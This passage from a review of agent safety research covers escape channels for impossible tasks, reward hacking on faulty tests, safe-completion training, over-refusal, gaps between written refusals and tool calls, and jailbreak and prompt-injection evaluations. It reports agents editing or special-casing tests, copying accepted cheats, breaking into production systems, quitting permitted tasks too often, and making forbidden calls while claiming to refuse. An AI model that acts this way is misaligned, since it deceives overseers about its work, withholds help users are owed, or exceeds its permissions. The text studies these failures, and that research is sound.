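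The user should see any correction that changes what they agreed to. LeanGuard already ties a customer's approval to the exact details of the action they saw, and the same rule is sensible for corrected calls. The agent also needs to know about the change, because otherwise it may tell the user that it did what it first proposed.

Correcting a call also depends on determining what it will do. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in simulated business applications. The guard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects, nearly half of them general shell commands. Another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price. Such an order doesn't state a price, so the guard can't check whether it fits the budget or calculate a smaller order that would.

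Sometimes there is no acceptable substitute. If an airline's policy forbids cancelling a non-refundable ticket, changing the amount or payment method won't help. When LeanGuard finds no acceptable edit, it returns nothing, though this shows only that none of the changes it tried would work. The agent then needs to stop and tell someone.

### A way out of an impossible task

Most experiments on giving agents a way to stop have used programming tasks with faulty tests. A human programmer who finds a test that requires the wrong answer can report it. An agent whose success depends on passing the tests may cheat instead, by editing the test or writing code that detects the test and returns the answer needed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking.

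*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks by altering the tests in two existing sets of programming problems. In one example, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. Agents had instructions to follow the written description of the task, so an agent that passed all the tests must have cheated.

The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the software-repair tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

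Even without the exit, the agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the program still required them to use a fixed number of turns and returned more test results after each failed submission, so an agent that behaved honestly had to keep working on a task it could not complete. The exit let the agents follow the instruction.

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code to recognise a particular test. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. With the exit, the loss on ordinary tasks was fairly small.

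### Exits for newer models

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The agents worked on nine problems from an existing benchmark, all of which already had faulty tests. An escalation channel is a tool for reporting a problem to somebody independent of the task. Some agents received this tool, some received a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers, and some received both. Each condition had 360 runs.

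| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did, but the tool still helped agents that had the policy. If each reduced cheating by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined rate would be 23.6% × (15.0 / 23.6) × (9.7 / 23.6) ≈ 6.2%, close to the 5.3% that Gomez measured. An exit and a clear rule therefore seem to help in different ways, and developers have good reason to provide both.

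With both the tool and the policy in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and only two Gemini models still cheated. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy, although this could be chance with 45 runs per condition. The combination did not reduce useful work. Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with it and 50.6% without it, counting correct answers that the faulty tests had rejected.

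These rates describe models that are prone to cheat, because Gomez excluded any model that cheated in less than 8% of its first runs. Some recent models hardly need an exit. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the fault in 238. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their runs, and nearly always noted in their reasoning that the test contradicted the task.

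Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction that the written specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, that agents should leave such a test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. In 280 further runs across all seven models, no agent cheated. This result doesn't isolate the effect of an exit, because the agents could already describe the problem in their final report. With the new instruction, they also knew which requirement to follow and that an honest report would be acceptable.

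### When agents ignore the exit

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents that could always report a faulty test but sometimes received signals that favoured cheating. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone, and in 30 of 68 runs (44%) when its instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In teams where agents could see a colleague's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw one cheated too.

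Seeing another agent use the exit made little difference. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 81 of 84 runs, and in 78 of 84 when the record also contained an honest agent's note that it had aborted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the fault in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An agent that has learned only passing code is accepted has reason to treat the exit as a failure. This may also help explain why agents in the earlier study of impossible repairs kept working when they could have submitted the work as unverified. Developers who add an exit should state that using it is acceptable and check that the rest of the instructions don't contradict this.

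The same problem can arise outside programming exercises. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and according to Gomez the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults. Tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the agents' discussion on a channel they had improvised. OpenAI's own review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

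Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that, in simulations of deliberate insider harm, models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when these were available, but were willing to take harmful actions when the researchers removed them. This makes it plausible that a reporting channel could prevent some insider harm. The evidence is indirect, because removing options a model would have chosen doesn't test whether it would use an added channel.

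### Do agents stop too often?

Agents may also use an exit on tasks they could have finished. The small loss on ordinary tasks in ImpossibleBench is the most direct evidence of how much this might reduce performance. In Gomez's experiment, agents' reports identified the real fault 99.4% of the time, but agents had the reporting tool only on problems with faulty tests, so the result doesn't show how often they would use it on problems they could have solved.

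In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents quit across a wider range of work, including banking, health records and home security. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks whose instructions left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to let a delivery person into the house without making clear which of several people they meant. Another language model graded the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

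Simply telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models, as these four examples of the stricter instruction show:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
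|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, which is odd. It may have been failing most of those tasks anyway, or the grader may have given credit for a sensible explanation. The tasks were also built to go wrong, so quitting was often the right decision. In ordinary work, the same instruction could make an agent quit constantly, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence of sending an email or changing a file.

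Even a low rate of unnecessary exits matters if impossible tasks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and that an agent exits from 90% of those and 3% of the rest. It would make 18 justified exits and about 29 unnecessary ones, so roughly 60% of its exit reports would concern tasks it could have completed. A person who reads many such reports may start to skim them, as users do with approval prompts. To measure how often exits are unnecessary, researchers would need to offer the same exit on a mix of sound and impossible tasks.

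The harm from an unnecessary exit also depends on whether the agent can keep working afterward. In ImpossibleBench, using the exit ended the run, so an agent that misjudged a solvable task lost the chance to solve it. With Gomez's reporting tool, an agent could report and continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tool in 53.3% of its runs when it also had the policy, and those runs lasted longer than the others, with no measurable drop in the share of problems it solved. When mistakes are easy to reverse, an agent could report its concern and carry on with the parts of the task that aren't in doubt.

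## Refusal, over-refusal and safe completion

An agent that quits or reports a fault is acting on its own judgement, and much of that judgement comes from training. Developers train models to refuse some requests before any guard acts. For years this training mostly taught models to choose between full help and flat refusal. OpenAI has since adopted a method that teaches models to give as much help as is safe.

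### Judging the request or the answer

In refusal training, developers reward a model for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The model therefore learns to sort requests, which is difficult when a request is dual-use, meaning that it could come from an honest person or a dangerous one.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, handled a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. When a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused in one sentence. Because the outcome depended on the wording, o3 would refuse a firework technician who phrased the question badly but could fully answer somebody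 with worse motives.

Safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer instead. When GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, received the first version of the request, it declined to give the figures. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. The model itself redirected the user, without a guard.

### How safe-completion training works

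The method has two stages. In the first, OpenAI takes a safety-related request, adds the written policy for that type of content, and has a reasoning model consult the policy before answering. A second model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original request alone, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.

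OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but that model had to either comply or refuse. In the new version, the model can answer directly if the request is harmless, give general guidance if the policy restricts the content without banning it, or refuse with a short reason and some alternatives.

In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

*r* = *h* × *s*

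The safety score *s* runs from 0, for a severe or definite violation of the policy, to 1, for full compliance. The helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer helps the user, either directly, by doing what they asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

The table applies both schemes to the pyrotechnics request. The scores are invented, and the refusal scheme is simplified to a reward of 1 or 0.

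| Answer | Refusal training, if the request counts as harmless | Refusal training, if it counts as harmful | Safe completion, *h* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |
| Refusal with standards and alternatives | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |

Under refusal training, the best answer changes completely with the request's label, and adding alternatives to a refusal is not rewarded. The third answer is best under safe completion, whatever the user's motive.

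However, the formula does not make safety an absolute limit. Suppose a fourth answer adds some borderline detail, which raises *h* to 0.8 and lowers *s* to 0.8. Its reward is 0.64, slightly more than the fully compliant answer gets. Training would discourage it only if its safety score fell below 0.75. So a model can learn to accept small violations if they make an answer much more useful, and how many it accepts depends on how harshly the grader scores them.

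OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old policy ruled out requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, as well as requests that closely resembled them. The new one rules out answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a usable procedure. The user's intent still matters in one case, when they state a clear wish to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to others.

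### Results by type of intent

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair came from an experiment and differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, differed in many other ways too, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of the method.

The test compared a model given safe-completion training with one trained to refuse. It used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every request four times. A separate model classified the intent behind each request, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The table shows the results.

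| Intent | Experiment: safety | Experiment: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The gain in safety on dual-use requests matters most, because refusal training handles those requests badly. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks. A flat refusal was rated 1, safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model that learned to add alternatives to its refusals would gain a point or two by definition. Still, the model learned to add alternatives without becoming noticeably less safe overall.

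The safe-completion model did worse than the refusal model in one area, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit the formula, since it penalises minor violations only lightly.

They also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were, based on the severity of the content and the likelihood of real harm. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. On a separate set of 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers in total. In the controlled experiment on the same requests, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

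OpenAI's own models did this grading with OpenAI's rubrics, so the human evaluation is a useful check. Outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity without seeing the company's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, with the rest tied. For GPT-5 and o3, the figures were 90% and 85% for safety, and 56% and 32% for helpfulness. Reviewers can overlook danger in a technical answer, but they had no reason to favour OpenAI's definition of a good answer.

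### Adding alternatives without retraining

Safe-completion training requires access to the training process, which most companies that use a model do not have. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried to produce similar answers by altering a model's internal signals as it writes. Their method keeps the refusal and adds a reason and a safer alternative.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to kinds of behaviour. Kwon and colleagues found one direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. They found another by telling the model either to refuse with a reason and an alternative or to refuse in one sentence, and comparing its internal states under the two instructions.

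ALTSTEER first measures how closely a request matches the refusal direction, and leaves the model alone if the average match is zero or less. Otherwise it adds both directions to the model's internal state. The refusal direction starts strong and fades, while the other grows. After *i* of at most *T* fragments of text, the strengths are

refusal = *a*(1 − √(*i*/*T*)) and alternative = *b*(1 + √(*i*/*T*))

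For a small Llama model, *a* was 1.5, *b* was 1.0 and *T* was 512. The strength of the refusal direction therefore starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by fragment 128 and would reach zero at fragment 512. At the same points, the strength of the alternative direction is 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The answer should open with a clear refusal and then turn to what the user could do instead.

Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's answers that included a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. For a Qwen model that already offered alternatives in about 90% of its answers, the share with a safe alternative fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. The method is therefore mainly useful for models that tend to refuse curtly.

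### When partial help assists harm

An answer that stops short of full instructions may still help someone do harm, and the ALTSTEER results give this worry some support. Among the Llama answers that offered an alternative, the share containing unsafe material rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. The share of all answers that offered an alternative also rose, from 24.5% to 74.6%, so answers that both offered one and contained unsafe material went from about 2% of the total to about 13%.

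The refusal at the start of the answer prevented some unsafe alternatives. When Kwon and colleagues applied only the alternative direction, 24.9% of the alternatives were unsafe. When they applied only the refusal direction, 5.5% were unsafe, but the model rarely suggested an alternative.

Defenders of safe completion can reply that a model trained to refuse still gives full answers to dangerous requests that look innocent, as o3 did, and that a limited answer is safer than a full one. The results from Yuan and colleagues support this reply for dual-use requests, where the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers and the unsafe answers it did give were less harmful.

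The reply is weaker for openly malicious requests. A flat refusal gives such a user nothing to work with, so anything the model adds can only leave safety unchanged or reduce it. OpenAI's policy of disengaging when a user states a wish to do harm therefore seems right. The experiments also graded each answer separately, so they could not detect a user who combined several acceptable answers into something dangerous.

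A user can decide what to do with a partial explanation, but an agent that completes only some of a series of actions may leave a database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. If an agent is asked to move customer records and delete the originals, and it judges the transfer unsafe, it should not carry out the deletion alone. Before it begins, it has to work out which parts of the task are safe to do without the rest.

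### Measuring over-refusal

A model can look very safe simply because it refuses too much. Researchers test for this with safe requests, especially ones that resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The over-refusal rate is

over-refusal = (safe requests refused) / (all safe requests)

XSTest, a widely used set of such requests, usually measures the share that the model answers, not the share it refuses. ALTSTEER left this share unchanged at 93.6% for the Llama model and lowered it from 96.8% to 95.2% for Qwen. SafeSwitch, an earlier method that strengthens refusals, lowered it to 78.8% for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen.

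Developers need to test for over-refusal on ordinary tasks as well as borderline questions. Another earlier method, CAST, lowered Llama's score on XSTest, a set of borderline questions, by only six points, to 87.6%. But it also misclassified ordinary mathematics as harmful, and the model's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%.

Agents that use tools are harder to assess because they can fail to carry out a safe request without refusing it. The 2026 experiments by Gupta and colleagues on five open models, described earlier, included safe requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In plain chat, the models refused at most about 1% of these. With tools available, Cohere's Command R model still refused only about 3% in writing, but it called a tool for 40% of safe requests, compared with 83% for the largest Llama model. Some of those requests may not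 have needed a tool. Even so, counting only written refusals would suggest that Command R almost always helps with safe requests.

Training can produce the same problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested whether training a model on written refusals also stops it from making harmful tool calls. In three combinations of model and training, it did, without reducing calls on safe requests. In others, safe calls fell too. A small Llama model made fewer harmful calls but called its tool on only 80.7% of safe requests, and a Granite model and a Mistral model stopped calling the tool on safe requests entirely. The experiment was a pilot that trained each version once, so repeating the training could give different results.

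An agent can also respond to a safe request by doing too much. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, 3.8% of the 3,887 runs with legitimate requests led to a forbidden call. The rate was 1.8% under neutral instructions and 7.7% when the instructions encouraged tool use. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 had to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration, including passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with legitimate requests.

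Over-refusal was a side question in all of these agent experiments. A better test would use tasks that an agent can complete only by calling a tool, and count how often it finishes them properly. The number of refusals in its text would then matter much less.

### When a refusal does not stop the action

As the first section described, a model can decline in words and still make the forbidden call. Researchers measure this gap in two ways, and the difference affects what the numbers mean. Cartagena and Teixeira count single runs that contain both a forbidden call and a final refusal. Gupta and colleagues compare each refusal in chat with a matching run that has tools:

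gap = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

The second measure can count runs in which the model with tools never refused. The first has a different weakness, because a model that never refuses in words scores zero no matter how dangerous its actions are.

The gap varied greatly between the five open models that Gupta and colleagues tested:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, neutral instructions | Gap, safety instructions | Gap, instructions encouraging tools |
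|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was much wider. Model size does not explain the differences either, since Command R, one of the two smallest models, had the smallest gap. But Command R rarely used tools for anything, and when it did respond to a harmful request with a tool call, the call was always unsafe.

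Cartagena and Teixeira found similar variation among commercial and larger open models. When the models were told to check authorisation first, the share of written refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. The instructions also made the models act more safely overall. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs without the instructions and 73% with them, and Claude's rate rose to 95%.

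Legal tasks produced 108 of the 219 cases in which a model refused but made the forbidden call anyway, despite the safety instructions. Yet models avoided forbidden calls more often in law than in most other fields. Words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" probably prompted a written refusal without stopping the call. Some of the 219 cases may be less serious than others, because the researchers judged only the final reply. An agent might have fetched a record, realised it was private and then declined to share it, which is better than sharing it, although the agent has still read the record.

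To look for an explanation, Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, similar to the one ALTSTEER uses. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker.

Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Even in Qwen, where 24% of the unsafe calls disappeared, only 9% were replaced by a safe call. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, so strengthening it works like a block and does little to redirect the agent.

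A stronger signal also reduces useful tool use. The largest increase that left Qwen's writing coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on safe requests from 66% to 48%. A gentler setting worked better for Mistral, lowering unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on safe requests.

It is unclear whether safe-completion training carries over to actions any better than refusal training. The reward Yuan and colleagues describe depends on the request and the model's final response, so it would not directly penalise a forbidden tool call made before a well-written refusal. GPT-5.2, a successor to the model they trained, had the widest gap in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests under neutral instructions, though this does not prove that the training caused it. A developer could apply the same formula to everything an agent does, giving a safety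 score of zero to any run with a seriously harmful call, whatever the final message.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Anthropic published a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models in January 2026.

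OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a flat refusal is often not the best response. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new Spec, a model that is unsure what the user wants should ask or offer a safer alternative. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to consider helping with part of a task or suggesting a safer route to the user's goal. But Claude should not do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks for it, and it should not present a deliberately weakened result as its best work. An agent asked to delete old branches could therefore suggest archiving them, but should not archive them unless the user agrees.

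Both companies also tell models to say when they cannot complete a task within their limits, and not to work around those limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) told models to be explicit when they could not fulfil an instruction, then to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there was no way to proceed. Mowshowitz found the 2026 edition similar in philosophy and practice, with a new rule that a model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. Anthropic tells Claude that it is fine to report that it cannot see a way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than undermining a safeguard.

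The documents differ more in how they try to produce this behaviour. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character. Rules are easier to check, since a researcher can test whether a model delegated a forbidden action. Character might be a better guide in situations nobody foresaw, but its requirements there are harder to state in advance. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

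KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed. Few people would disagree with that, but the branch deletion is a harder case because nothing had visibly changed to prompt a question.

Under the Spec, a model should also treat side effects, the unintended results of its actions, as real even when a task looks like a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This rule could stop an agent that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation from causing damage. But OpenAI now also lets users explicitly override the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects, and a user who does so may not know what those effects will be. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an opinion from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes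 no practical difference.

These documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A developer who relies on a model's published guidance still has to test what the model does with tools.

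## Jailbreaks and prompt injection against agents

A safeguard that works when everyone is honest can fail against an attacker who looks for its weak points and keeps trying. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to do something it would normally refuse. In prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack comes from material the agent reads. Some researchers call both prompt injection, "direct" when the attack is in the user's request and "indirect" when it is in other material. Most of these researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

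### Refusals that weakened in agents

By 2024, developers had trained leading models to refuse most openly harmful requests in chat, but this training carried over poorly to agents. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment, and made 440 versions of them by varying the amount of detail and help. Each task needed between two and eight simulated tools. Agents earned points for completing the steps, so one that complied but made a mess of the job scored poorly. The team also wrote similar requests that a model could answer in chat without tools, and compared how often models refused:

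| Model | Plain request: agent | Plain request: chat | Jailbreak: agent | Jailbreak: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |

Haiku under the jailbreak was the only case in which a model refused more often as an agent.

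On the main set of tasks, a short instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate under the jailbreak from 13.6% to 89.4%. Mistral Large 2 refused nothing under the jailbreak, with or without the instruction. The jailbreak was not adapted to the new instruction, so an attacker who adapted it might have done better against GPT-4o.

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap between chatbots and browser agents, using 100 harmful tasks. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the rates were 4% and 13%. Chat requests did not show the same rise when they were preceded by text similar to the long web pages that browser agents read. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar result from Chiang and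 colleagues, whose web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the same model always refused on its own.

### Agent jailbreaks in 2026

Newer models have replaced all of these, but Gupta and colleagues found the same gap in five open models in their 2026 experiments, described earlier.

Commercial models have not become steadily better at refusing either. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with it in September, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often. Claude Sonnet 5 had moved the other way in June. According to Anthropic, it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more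 requests it should have accepted. Both changes look like the familiar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robot arms, including several versions of GPT-6. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, even when told to do something openly harmful, such as write a prohibited slogan. The attacks included both harmful requests and hidden instructions, and they succeeded in 72% to 94% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72.2% of episodes when it reasoned briefly, 75.0% at a medium setting and 94.3% when it reasoned at length. Judging by the percentages, each setting may have had as few as 35 episodes, so the difference between 72.2% and 75.0% could be a single episode, but the rise to 94.3% is less likely to be chance. If a model doesn't refuse, being more capable makes it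 more likely to finish the harmful task.

Some jailbreaks also make a model worse at its work, which would limit the harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw no sign of this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 81.9% on the jailbroken tasks it did not refuse and 82.0% on harmless versions, but their tasks were fairly easy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five newer Claude models, with harmless biology questions standing in for dangerous ones. More capable models lost less ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost almost nothing to most jailbreaks. A preliminary test with agents still showed a substantial loss, perhaps because long tasks give a jailbreak more chances to disrupt the work. Developers can hardly rely on that loss as a safeguard when it is shrinking on the biology questions.

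### An outside test of two guards

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. Anthropic commissioned and published the evaluation. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that would have harmed a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a guard | Attacks that succeeded with a guard |
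|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The test gives better evidence that Auto-review helps than that auto mode does, even though Claude Code had the better result with its guard on. Auto-review cut the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 out of 720, a fall of 69%. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

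The true success rate could also be above zero. Ten runs of the same scenario are much alike, so the 72 scenarios are a better measure of the test's size than the 720 runs per model. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 72 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios, so Anthropic could not prepare for those particular ones. It optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison, so every model faced attacks built for a different one. The test therefore left out attackers who study the specific model and guard they are targeting. Both products used the same browser tools, without the protections in each company's own browser extension. Since the OpenAI model did worst on browser tasks, this choice may have affected its result.

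The figures apply to the software as it was in July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and both companies have since released newer models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded, and 3.77% of indirect ones did. The indirect rate is about a fifth of the rate that Trajectory Labs found without a guard. Success rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, so a company's figure for its own model is hard to compare with anyone else's.

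Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. The figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the team considered most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking. Both figures are well above the 69% reduction in the outside test. Auto-review reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, so an attack that never triggers such a request would count in the outside test but not in OpenAI's. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the guard into approving commands.

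Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger also found an attack on auto mode, which he says works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the guard blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. This result is compatible with the zero in the July test, because Rehberger was looking for a weakness in this guard, whereas the July attacks targeted an older model.

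### The price of a read-only policy

A guard that must recognise attacks can fail on unfamiliar ones. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested its defence on 27 attack goals from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 50.7% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok-4. On the paper's own tasks, Grok-4's rate with the defence was 0.9%. The paper attributes the difference to Grok-4's hedged critiques, which made it harder to get a decisive safety verdict on open-ended tasks.

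Fixed permissions do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard, their rule-based guard, on the DTap attacks against agents in simulated business applications. Each session had permission only to read the customer's own records and public information. The guard denied every other action, told the agent which rule the action broke and gave it a hint.

| Applications | Honest tasks completed: no guard | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded: no guard | With LeanGuard |
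|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| All except medical | 60.2% | 24.3% | 59.9% | 2.5% |
| Telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |

With the guard, indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8% across all seven applications. The benchmark could not score roughly a tenth of the runs without the guard and a seventh of those with it, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern.

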